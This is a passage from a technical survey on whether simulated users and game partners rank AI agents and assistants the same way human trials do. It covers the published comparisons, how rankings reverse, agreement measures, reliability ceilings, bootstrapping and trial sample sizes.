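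The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and human ratings of the interaction. Each of the 27 groups pairs one assistant with one of three difficulty levels or document types.

| Level of comparison | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, interaction profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
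| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the correlations of 0.7 or more for the 27 groups, but a developer choosing an assistant needs the correlations across the nine assistants, in the bottom row. With only nine assistants, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The simulated students therefore ranked the tutors well, even without a profile, but the simulated writers' ranking could easily be due to chance. The correlation for the 27 groups can be higher because a simulator can also raise it by recognising which types of document get good ratings, whichever assistant helped to write them.

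The human ratings partly explain the poor result for documents. Seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, while two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, averaged 7.45 and 5.92 respectively. The ordinary correlation, which uses ratings instead of ranks, is 0.93 for the same nine assistants. Two poor assistants can produce such a high correlation almost by themselves, as RandomBot did in the 2025 Hanabi study. The simulator was probably good at spotting bad writing assistants but of little use for choosing among good ones. A wrong choice among those seven would have mattered little, since the selection regret could not exceed 0.37 points.

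The researchers also compared outcomes. For documents, simulated and human ratings of the finished text had a correlation of 0.81 over the 27 groups. For tutoring, they checked whether the simulated student got the problem right when the real one did. The macro F1 score was 0.67, where 1 would mean the simulation correctly predicted every right and wrong answer. Real students are hard to predict too. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of these one got it right and the other did not.

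Students' ratings of the nine tutors were only weakly related to how often students got the right answer (Spearman correlation 0.30). Students who worked with Phi-3 medium got the right answer 79% of the time, the highest rate, but gave it the second-lowest average rating, 5.67. Ranking the tutors by a simulator's predicted answers would therefore give a very different order from the students' ratings, even if every prediction were correct.

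The profiles may also make the simulator look more accurate than it is. Each one came from a conversation with a particular assistant, and the simulated user then talked to that same assistant. If a bad tutor left a student confused and frustrated, the profile could record these as the student's traits, and the simulated conversation would then go badly too.

Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants, including GPT-5, using only simulated users. In the document task, 17 of the 18 had interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. The gaps between these ratings are even smaller than those between the human ratings that the GPT-4o simulator had failed to rank correctly.

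### How closely simulated customers resemble real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (March 2026) compared 31 language models with real customers on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an assistant changes bookings or orders in an airline's or shop's database. They collected three human conversations per task.

The result for each model is its User-Sim Index, or USI, on a scale from 0 to 100:

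USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

- D1 to D4 compare the behaviour of simulated and real customers. They cover communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for or express clarity, and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several features.
- ECE measures how far the assistant's success rate with the simulator is from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and average the gaps.
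- Eval is 100 minus the average difference between the model's and people's ratings of the assistant, as a percentage of the scale.

For a feature with value M in the simulation and H among people, the score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a USI of 76.0, while comparing groups of people with each other gave 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below the small Claude 3 Haiku. Among OpenAI's GPT models, however, newer ones generally scored higher.

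Real customers gave information in fragments and became curt when the assistant made a mistake. In one task, a customer who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and a postcode when asked for them. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns instead of eight. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were easier to work with than people, unlike the programmed humanoids in *Habitat 3.0*, which were harder.

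A simulated customer who volunteers everything in the first message could also distort a ranking, because an assistant that is good at drawing out missing details would gain little from that skill. This study tests how closely simulated customers resemble people, but it cannot show whether they distort rankings, because every participant worked with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. The researchers repeated the simulated part with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, and five simulators kept much the same order. That is evidence that the index is stable across assistants, but it does not show which assistant people would do better with.

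The index can also undervalue a simulator that predicts success rates well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the ECE was 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its USI was 60.3, fourth from the bottom, because it behaved differently from people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest USI but a worse ECE, 0.119. A developer who wants to know how often an assistant will succeed might reasonably prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

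Telling a simulated customer to act more like a real one can make it less lifelike overall. The researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and held back more information, as real customers do, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate. Its USI fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### A biased user can look more human

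Zhou, Hsu and colleagues published data in November 2026 that allow a direct comparison between how closely simulated users resemble real people and how they rank agents. The researchers used 351 real sessions in which 348 people worked with AI agents on web apps, games, designs and other products. Six simulated users re-enacted the sessions, and the researchers tested the rankings on nine agents.

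To rank the agents, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the user's reactions. An agent gained a point whenever the user accepted its work or ended the session, and lost one for each correction or rejection:

satisfaction = accepted + stopped − corrected − rejected

The researchers divided this total by the number of labelled reactions. They computed the reference ranking with the same formula, using about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

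They scored likeness for the whole group and for each session. The group score compares overall patterns, such as how often users report bugs or add new requests. The session score measures whether each simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranking score reflects both the order of the agents and the gaps between them.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Group likeness | Session likeness | Overall |
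|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna with a user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's simulated customer | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of agent pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. SimulatorArena's method put 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order (τ = 0.67). Sonnet 5 had the best overall score but put only 26 in the right order (τ = 0.44). Across the six simulators, the ranking score had a Spearman correlation of about −0.06 with group likeness and 0.49 with session likeness. Six simulators are too few to establish how these qualities are related, but likeness did not guarantee a good ranking here, and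 it may not for the Hanabi proxies either.

An experiment with deliberate faults shows that the measures can give conflicting results. The researchers told simulated users to favour one agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. This lowered τ by an average of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.08. Yet the biased users matched real people's mix of actions better than the unbiased ones did in about 87% of comparisons between random samples of sessions. Two people who read pairs of conversations and tried to identify the one with the biased user were right 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

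The bias probably looked realistic because the ordinary simulated users were too demanding. Their sessions also ran longer than real ones. When the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the sessions with ones in which the user approved broken work, the mix of actions again tended to move closer to that of real people. The measure detected the fault only when every session had it. Two opposite errors can cancel out in an average while both still affect the agents' scores.

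Ranking agreement alone is not enough either. With nine agents, swapping one pair changes τ by 0.056, and the favouritism had a smaller effect than that on average. But one swap at the top is enough to change which agent a developer picks. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues therefore argue for reporting the effect on each agent's score and rank, alongside agreement with the reference ranking and likeness to real users.

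Their reference also has a weakness, because the same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users. If it mislabels curt replies as rejections, it may do so for both groups. The two rankings could then agree partly because they share an error.

### When one model plays the user and marks the assistant

In Overcooked and Hanabi, the rules determine the team score, so a badly designed simulated partner can change it only by playing differently. With language assistants, a model often grades the conversation as well as simulating the user, so a ranking can be wrong even if the conversation was realistic.

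Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the simulated users' ratings as uniformly favourable, but their detailed results for GPT-5.1 are more mixed. It overrated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale and the assistant's overall performance by 18%. It was also more willing than people to use the assistant again, but slightly stricter about whether the task had been completed. A grader that was equally generous to every assistant would still rank them in the same order as people do. The trial included only one assistant, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.1 is equally generous to all of them.

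Dou and colleagues' data help separate errors in grading from errors in simulating the user. When GPT-4o graded the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents, over the 27 groups. When it graded simulated conversations, these correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. The drop was small for tutoring but much larger for documents, which suggests that the weak point in the document task was the simulated writer rather than the grader.

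They also checked whether each grader favoured an assistant built on the same model. GPT-4o rated the GPT-4o tutor highest, but so did three other graders and the students, so this was probably not favouritism. Because the check used conversations with real people, it cannot show whether GPT-4o gives higher ratings to conversations in which it wrote the user's half.

A fixed rule avoids this problem but may not measure what users care about. τ-bench marks a task as passed if the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 71% of the failing conversations to be successful, and a third of the passing ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They also rated the assistant almost the same whether it had passed or failed. The Hanabi trials found a similarly weak link between the points people scored with an agent and their opinion of it.

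An overly agreeable simulated user can also mislead an unbiased grader. In one example from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a simulated user asked two agents for a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent produced the logo and banner as image files, while the other supplied only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect", so a grader that counts accepted work would give the two agents the same credit.

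## Where the cases agree, where they differ and why rankings reverse

The table compares trials in which both people and a simulated partner tested the same agents. Decimals are rank correlations between the two tests, listed separately for each layout if a trial used two. A dash means there is no direct comparison. The table omits Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi leaderboard because they have no human scores for its agents.

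| Trial | Agents | Simulated partner | People | Agreement on team score | Agreement on preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked, 2019 | 3 | Human proxy | 60 | Same winner | — |
| Fictitious Co-Play, Overcooked, 2021 | 4 | Human proxy | 114 | Same winner | Same winner |
| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2021 | 2 | Cross-play, same method | 29 | Predicted lead did not appear | Opposite order |
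| Li and colleagues, Overcooked, 2023 | 5 | Human proxy | 130 | Same winner in three of five layouts | Same winner |
| Wang and colleagues, Overcooked, 2023 | 5 | ZSC-Eval partners | 145 | 0.90 and 1.00 | Similar to score |
| The same trial | 5 | Human proxy | 145 | 0.90 and 0.60 | Similar to score |
| The same trial | 5 | Self-play agents | 145 | 0.70 and 0.10 | Similar to score |
| Puig and colleagues, household robots, 2023 | 2 | Programmed humanoids | 30 | Same order by efficiency | — |
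| Liang and colleagues, Overcooked, 2024 | 9 | Human proxy | 80 | Missed a 37-point lead | — |
| Siu and colleagues, Hanabi, 2025 | 8 | Cross-play, other methods | 241 | Wrong at the top | Wrong at the top |
| Jha and colleagues, Overcooked, 2025 | 5 | Cross-play, same method | 80 | Different winner | Same winner |
| Dou and colleagues, maths tutors, 2025 | 9 | Language model | 66 | — | 0.88 |
| Dou and colleagues, writing assistants, 2025 | 9 | Language model | 75 | 0.90 (rating of the document) | 0.37 |
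| CooT, Overcooked, 2025 | 4 | Partners chosen as in ZSC-Eval | 36 | Simulated winner came last | Different winner |
| Biswas and colleagues, Overcooked, 2026 | 4 | Human proxy | 36 | 0.63 and −0.11 | — |
| PIP, burrito game, 2026 | 3 | Partners chosen as in ZSC-Eval | 66 | Same winner | Same winner |
| Zhang and colleagues, Overcooked, 2026 | 6 | Cross-play and human proxy | 73 | Same winner | Same winner |
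| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, work agents, 2026 | 9 | Language models | 348 | — | 30 of 36 pairs for the best-ranking simulator |

Publication bias probably makes simulators look better in the table than they are. In every row where simulated partners and people ranked the same agent first, that agent was the researchers' own new one. The same is true of the GOAT and state-blocking trials, which the table leaves out.

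### The pattern and its exceptions

Simulated partners separate very poor agents from good ones more reliably than they rank the good ones. In the ZSC-Eval trial, the self-play agent came last in every test, while the order of the other four varied. In the 2025 Hanabi trial, RandomBot came last both in inter-algorithm cross-play and with people, but the two rankings differed at the top.

The writing assistants show the same pattern. Dou and colleagues tried 11 ways of prompting the simulated writer. Across all 11, the ordinary correlation between simulated and human ratings was between 0.86 and 0.96, but the rank correlation was never above 0.47. The two weakest assistants kept the ordinary correlation high.

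Search engines are a similar case, though the reference ranking comes from expert judgments of relevance instead of a human trial. *AutoSim* (2026) introduces a simulated user for testing conversational search systems. For the six systems closest in quality in 2023, the simulator's ranking agreed only weakly with that of NIST, the US standards institute (τ = 0.33). For the six closest in 2024, τ was 0.87, so a simulator can sometimes closely match the reference ranking even when systems are nearly equal.

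Some of the Overcooked results do not fit this pattern. In Counter Circuit, the ZSC-Eval partners ranked all four of the better agents in the same order as people did. In the CooT trial, the clone of best responses came far behind the rest with simulated partners, yet people scored about ten points more with it than with HSP, which had ranked first in simulation. Simulated partners can also miss large gaps. In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, HA² only tied for first place with a proxy but led clearly with people.

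The table gives less support to the idea that simulators predict people's scores better than their preferences. The writing assistants fit this idea because the simulator ranked them accurately on the quality of the finished document but poorly on how people rated the interaction. But the simulated students ranked the tutors accurately on interaction, and cross-play in Jha and colleagues' study identified the agents people liked but missed the one they scored most with. None of the game trials in the table has a simulator that clearly identified the agent people scored most with but missed their favourite.

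### How a wrong mix of partners reverses an order

An agent's average score depends on whom it plays with. Suppose partners come in several types, and w_k is the share of people who are of type k. The expected score of agent i is then

S(i) = Σ w_k V(i, k),

where V(i, k) is its average score with partners of type k. A simulator has its own shares of each type. If those shares are wrong, the order of the agents can reverse even when the simulator gets every V(i, k) right.

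Suppose some partners are flexible and change their plans to suit the agent, while others are stubborn and don't. Agent A scores 100 with flexible partners and 40 with stubborn ones, while agent B scores 80 and 70.

| Share of flexible partners | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88 | 78 |
| 60% | 76 | 76 |
| 30% | 58 | 73 |

If p is the share of flexible partners, A's lead is 20p − 30(1 − p) = 50p − 30, which is zero at p = 0.6. A developer whose simulated partners are 80% flexible would choose A. If only 30% of people are flexible, A will trail by 15 points with them.

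The size of the error in a simulator's share of flexible partners matters less than whether the simulated and real shares fall on opposite sides of 60%. A simulator with 95% flexible partners still ranks the right agent first if 65% of people are flexible. If 58% of people are flexible, a simulator with 62% flexible partners ranks the wrong agent first, but the loss is only one point.

A wrong mix of partners cannot reverse the order of two agents when one is better with every type of partner. This helps explain why simulators are good at finding very poor agents. RandomBot plays badly with everyone, so no choice of partners would put it near the top.

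Rankings reverse in this way in Hu and colleagues' Hanabi scores with Rank Bot and Color Bot. In a pool of these two partners, Other-Play outscores Off-Belief Learning only if more than 68% are Rank Bots.

How well the agents do also depends on their partners' skill. When Wang and colleagues split their simulated partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half, the agents came closer to the best possible score with the less skilled half. Participants in human trials vary in skill too, so recruiting beginners instead of experts could change the human ranking that a simulator is supposed to match.

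Simulated users of language assistants tend to be too flexible. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on real conversations to act as users. Assistants performed substantially worse with these more realistic users. Their ranking would change only if some assistants' performance dropped more than others'.

### Learning, annoyance and noise

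Rankings can also reverse for reasons other than an agent exploiting a proxy's habits. The model above assumes that partners never change and that only points matter, but neither is true of people. A trial with few participants also adds its own errors.

People learn during a session, while most simulated partners do not. Learning favours an agent that is awkward at first but easy to predict. Suppose people score 60 in their first game with such an agent and 100 in their fifth, but go from 80 to 90 with a more adaptable one. Tests with a fixed simulated partner may then produce the same ranking as people's first games but not their fifth.

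If this is the cause, the gap between the agents changes with practice. A general rise in scores is not enough evidence, because practice may help every agent equally. Researchers also need data from people's first games with each agent, which Siu and colleagues left out in 2025.

People also care whether a partner gets in their way and whether its moves make sense to them, and the team score measures neither. They can therefore prefer an agent that doesn't score highest, even if a simulator predicts every score perfectly. In that case, among games with the same agent and similar scores, people would give lower ratings after collisions or puzzling moves.

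The existing evidence is less direct than that. Jha and colleagues' collision counts, for example, are averages for whole types of agent. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play and Any-Play may have been rated low partly because they more often played cards they should have known were unplayable. In games between programs, their rate was about 1.2%, against 0.8% to 1.0% for the Off-Belief Learning agents. But SmartBot's rate was also 0.8%, and its ratings were no better than Other-Play's, so this mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

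Noise can reorder agents that are nearly equal. If one agent's true lead over another is δ and the measured difference has a standard error of s, the chance of measuring the wrong order is about Φ(−δ/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 3 points, noise reverses a true lead of 3 points 16% of the time and a true lead of 10 points less than 0.1% of the time.

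Near-ties between agents are common. In Google Research Football, Wang and colleagues measured BR-Prox scores between 0.75 and 0.81 for five of their seven agents, with confidence intervals of up to about 0.07 on either side. The self-play agent was clearly last, at 0.20. They also found that two popular Overcooked layouts, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, hardly separate the agents, so rankings from those layouts are especially easy to reverse.

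Human ratings are noisy too. Dou and colleagues had 186 pairs of ratings in which two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant. In 42% of these pairs, the ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale, a difference much larger than the gaps between the average ratings of the seven better assistants.

Researchers can test whether noise caused a reversal by repeating the trial with new people and newly trained agents. A reversal caused by noise should not reliably reappear. Running more simulated games cannot settle the question, because much of the noise is in the human results and in the training.

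### Why a more human-like simulator need not rank better

A ranking depends on differences between agents. Let H(i) be agent i's score with people, S(i) its simulated score, and e(i) = S(i) − H(i) the simulator's error. Then

S(A) − S(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

An error that is the same for both agents doesn't change their ranking, however large it is, so a crude simulator can still rank them correctly. A much more accurate simulator that scores A 3 points too low and B 3 points too high will rank B first whenever A's true lead is less than 6 points.

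In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured how much of the error cancels when researchers compare countries using simulated opinion surveys. Six language models simulated respondents from 12 countries. Of the variance in the errors, 58% was common to all the models, and 65% of that part was also the same in every country. Nearly two fifths of the variance therefore cancels in a comparison of two countries. The average error fell only from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points, however, because a comparison also combines the remaining errors of two estimates. The figures may differ for comparisons of agents, but there too only some of the errors will be shared.

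Making a simulator's answers more lifelike can make its estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested climate messages in 62 countries. They chose the prompt that produced answers closest to those of real people who had seen no message. With that prompt, estimates of the messages' effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (Spearman correlation 0.10).

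The clearest example with rankings comes from web search. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested how easily a classifier could tell simulated search sessions from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. On logs from the search engine AOL, two simulators were almost equally easy to detect, at 0.910 and 0.919. One ranked ten search systems much as relevance judgments did (τ = 0.82), while the other's ranking was close to random (τ = 0.07). The better one was more likely to click on relevant results. The other chose results by position alone, so it could not respond to differences in their quality between systems.

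On a second set of sessions, the simulator that was easiest to detect produced the best ranking (τ = 0.96). This suggests that a simulator may not need to be hard to detect, although Zerhoudi concludes that realism is necessary but not sufficient. Still, simulators that clicked about as far down the page as real users tended to rank systems better, though the study had only four simulators. The ten search systems were artificial and differed widely in quality, which made them easier to rank than most sets of real products.

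With language assistants also, the more realistic simulated user did not always rank systems better. Dou and colleagues' plain simulated student scored 2.41 out of 5 for how closely it interacted like a real student, compared with 2.86 for the version with an interaction profile, but it ranked the nine tutors slightly better. In conversational search, *AutoSim* reached a τ of 0.72 when it judged results as a particular user would, and 0.79 without any user description. It ranked well because it judged relevance well, which does not require acting like a person.

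Whether an error affects all agents alike depends on which agents a developer compares. For example, a simulated customer who volunteers every detail may still rank assistants correctly if they are all equally good at asking questions.

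## How to test a simulator's ranking against people

A simulator's realism doesn't determine whether it ranks agents correctly, so the only direct check is to have people and the simulator test the same agents. Most published human trials were designed to show that a new agent was good. A trial of the simulator needs closely matched agents, a simulated ranking that nobody can change afterwards, and enough participants to detect differences between the agents.

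### Before anyone plays

A developer should first write down the decision the ranking will inform, such as releasing the top agent, picking three for a human trial, or only rejecting agents that play badly with everyone. They should also record the intended users, the tasks and the largest acceptable loss, for example 10 points.

The most useful measure of agreement depends on the decision the ranking will inform. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) examined 13 quick methods for predicting which neural network designs will work best, assuming a developer trains only the top 100. A score for how well each method filled its top 100 was a much better guide to the developer's loss (τ = 0.79) than Spearman's correlation was (τ = 0.22).

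The agents should include several that are hard to choose between, and some made by methods not used to build the simulator. Otherwise the test may repeat the mistake of testing a clone-trained agent with another clone. Testing more agents also makes the result more general. Viola proves that validation needs at least 19 agents for a 95% guarantee about one new agent to be always informative, even when the new agent comes from the same population. Human trials in Overcooked and Hanabi have rarely covered more than nine agents.

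The comparison should include agents trained from several random seeds for each training method. If the developer plans to release one particular agent, both tests have to include that exact agent.

The researchers then freeze the agents and the simulator, run the simulated test and publish the ranking with a date. They should also record which agents the simulator cannot separate and which human games they will exclude from the analysis. Carroll and colleagues' 2019 Overcooked study shows why these precautions matter, because its training settings were changed late and 41 games were removed.

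An easy check at this stage is to plant faults in the simulator and see whether the planned measures detect them. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten, including favouritism towards one agent. Four earlier sets of measures detected at most six of the ten, and none detected the favouritism, while the researchers' own set detected all ten. Another planted fault turned a user's annoyance with one agent into a permanent trait and lowered ranking agreement by 0.06. *SimulatorArena*'s profiles could contain this fault by accident. Planted faults only test for problems that someone has thought of, so they cannot replace the human trial.

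### During the trial

If sessions are short enough, every participant should play with every agent, so that differences in participants' skill cancel out. The order should be random or balanced, and each agent should get the same kitchens or card deals. Neither the participants nor the staff running the sessions should know which agent is which. If colours identify the agents, the program should reshuffle the colours for each participant.

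The trial should measure preference separately from team score. The most direct way is to ask people which partner they would choose for another game. Validated scales, such as Attig and colleagues', can add detail. Asking people to rank the agents "by performance", as the ZSC-Eval trial did, mostly measures the score a second time.

A good result then needs repeating with new people and new tasks. Viola computed an agreement measure for translation metrics on one year's data, then tested whether it correctly bounded the loss from using the same metric the next year. It did so in 39 of 55 cases. Even if a simulator makes no wrong choices in the validation, Viola's method needs 120 randomly drawn tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the average loss on new tasks is at most five percentage points.

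### A human trial planned in October 2026

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) plan a study that follows much of this protocol. They published their cross-play results in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* before running the human study, which will test whether the agents' ranking holds with people. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, the agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the spacecraft alone.

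The new simulated partners have some human limits. They react 140 to 190 milliseconds late on average and miss small changes in speed and tilt. In a pilot with 20 people, these partners played more like people than programs without such limits did, with a statistical distance from human play of 4.12 rather than 7.41. They still differed clearly from people, since two random halves of the human group were only about 1.19 apart.

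The researchers trained ten agents with each of four methods and tested them with new partners of four kinds.

| Agent's training partners | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|
| Population of agents | 251.7 |
| Cognitively constrained partners | 250.8 |
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | 244.4 |
| One partner that learns alongside it | 227.7 |

The first three are nearly tied, so cross-play supports only one firm prediction, that the agents in the last row will do worst with people. A random ranking would get that right a quarter of the time. With constrained partners alone, the agents trained with such partners led Fictitious Co-Play by 20.8 points, but their training gave them an advantage in that comparison.

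In the human study, 100 people will play 20 short rounds with each type of agent. Each trained agent will play with ten people. The analysis models the average score of person i with agent type j as

y = β₀ + β_j + u_i + v_jk + ε,

where β_j is the effect of the agent type, u_i is the person's skill, v_jk is the luck of training run k, and ε is the remaining noise. The term for training runs keeps one lucky run from making a whole method look good.

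The plan has no power calculation or equivalence test, so if the three leading types do not differ significantly, it will be hard to tell whether they are equally good. Participants will rank the agents by how successful the partnership was, which may differ from whom they would rather play with. Each colour label stands for the same type of agent throughout, so a general liking for blue would raise the ranking of the type labelled blue.

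### One set of scores, seven measures

The usual measures of agreement can give very different results for the same data. In this invented example, the simulator reverses the order of four nearly equal agents but correctly ranks a very poor one last.

| Agent | Score with people | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 |
| B | 98 | 92 |
| C | 96 | 94 |
| D | 94 | 96 |
| E | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the human trial can separate two agents only if their averages differ by at least 10 points.

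| Measure | Result | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | One extreme agent can produce nearly all of it |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | It penalises swaps between nearly equal agents |
| Kendall's τ | −0.20 | It counts a harmless swap as much as a costly one |
| Pairwise accuracy, all pairs | 40% | It has the same weakness as Kendall's τ |
| Pairwise accuracy, separable pairs | 100% (4 of 4) | It can leave out every difficult choice |
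| Mean maximum rank violation | 4 points | A costly error at the top can disappear in the average |
| Selection regret | 6 points | It depends on one choice, and noise inflates it |

*Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out that Kendall's τ and pairwise accuracy contain the same information. Without ties, accuracy is (τ + 1)/2. The paper also proposes a softer version of pairwise accuracy, which gives more credit when the two tests give similar levels of confidence about which system is better, so there is no sharp cut-off between pairs that count and pairs that don't.

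Correlations are especially unstable with few agents. *Tangled up in BLEU* gives an example from German–English translation, where two automatic metrics agreed perfectly with people on the systems ranked second to fifth. On the top four, which included three of the same systems, their correlation with people was −1.

The mean maximum rank violation comes from robotics, where *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) report it alongside correlations. For each agent, it finds the largest difference in human score between that agent and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these differences across agents. In the example they are 6, 4, 4, 6 and 0, so the average is 4. Viola proves that if the simulator ranks a single agent first, the selection regret on one task is at most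 this average times half the number of agents. Here the limit is 10 points, and the actual regret is 6.

A correlation gives a much weaker guarantee. With 15 or more agents, a correlation of 0.9 alone does not rule out the largest possible loss. Viola also checked 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 percentage points in success rate. These are worst cases, and most simulators with such correlations would do better, but a correlation of 0.9 is not enough to justify a choice.

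A simulator can also match people's rankings within each task and still lead to a bad choice overall. In one of Viola's examples, an evaluator ranks three robot policies perfectly on every task but distorts the sizes of the gaps. The worst policy then gets the highest average, and choosing it loses 20 percentage points. A developer choosing one agent for many kitchens should therefore compare averages across kitchens as well as the order within each.

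Selection regret is the most direct answer to the developer's question, but the usual estimate is too high. If five agents are equally good and each human average has a standard error of 5 points, the highest average will exceed a typical one by about 5.8 points by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half the participants to identify the best agent and the other half to measure its lead over the simulator's choice.

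A useful report would give the regret, the accuracy over separable pairs and the number of pairs left out. It should also include every agent's scores in both tests, so that readers can recompute the result for the agents they care about. That result can differ greatly from the overall one. In one robot validation that Viola reanalysed, using the simulator to choose among all six policies lost 1.7 percentage points per task, but using it to choose between the worst pair on each task lost 14.2.

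### The reliability ceiling

How far noise lowers the measured agreement depends on the reliability of both tests. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in agents' measured averages that reflects real differences, so it is 1 for a test without noise. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the expected correlation is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(simulator reliability × human reliability).

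A simulated test with thousands of games might have a reliability of 0.95, and a small human trial 0.60. The expected correlation between their results is then at most √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.75, though a single trial may exceed that by luck. A measured correlation of 0.70 would be close to that limit.

To estimate the reliability of a human trial, researchers can split the participants into two random halves and correlate the agents' averages in one half with their averages in the other. Each half is noisier than the whole trial, so they convert this correlation, r, to 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.43 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.60.

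Reliability depends on the choice of agents as well as the number of people. If the agents' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measured average has a standard error of 8.2, the reliability is 100/(100 + 67), or 0.60. Adding a terrible agent that doubles the standard deviation raises the reliability to 0.86, although the trial is no better at separating the good agents from one another.

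Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. With five or six agents, this estimate is very uncertain and can exceed 1, so it should not replace the observed correlation.

### Bootstrapping people, seeds and agents

A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on who and what happened to be in the trial. For a simulator's ranking, it works as follows:

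1. Draw participants at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keeping all of each person's games and ratings together.
2. Draw the trained agents within each method in the same way, and also the simulated partners if they are a sample from a larger population.
3. Recompute every average in both tests, then the agreement measures.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the middle 95% of the results, along with how often each agent came first.

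Resampling single games would treat one person's games as independent of each other. Simmons and colleagues warn that the same mistake in their cross-play analysis would make the intervals several times too narrow. They also use the same draw of partners for all ten training runs of a method, because separate draws would average out much of the variation between partners and understate it by a factor of about three.

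Researchers should also resample the methods if they want to know how well the simulator would rank other methods, but keep them fixed if they are asking only about the ones tested. With five methods, many samples will contain only three or four different ones, so the interval will be crude. Leaving out one method at a time is often more informative, as with the self-play agent in ZSC-Eval.

### How many people a trial needs

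Suppose everyone plays with two agents, and the differences between their two scores have a standard deviation σ of 50 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ points at the usual 5% level, the trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

people. A 10-point gap takes 196 people. With 40 people, about the size of several recent Overcooked trials, the smallest gap that the trial can detect this reliably is about 22 points. The standard deviation will differ from game to game, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot.

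Far fewer people are needed if each person tests both agents. If separate groups tested the two agents and individual scores also had a standard deviation of 50, each group would need 392 people. Comparing five agents means testing ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten tests raises the number needed in the within-person design from 196 to about 333.

Having each person play more games reduces the number of people needed, but only to a limit. Suppose that 900 of the 2,500 points of variance come from lasting differences between people in which agent suits them, and the other 1,600 from luck in single games. Playing four games with each agent instead of one cuts the total variance to 1,300 and the number of people needed to about 102. More games can't cut that number below 71, because they don't reduce the lasting differences.

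### Showing that two agents are equally good

The 2021 Hanabi trial found no significant difference in score, but it could not show that the two agents were equally good. That requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose a margin before the trial, such as 10 points, and conclude that the agents are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and 10. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

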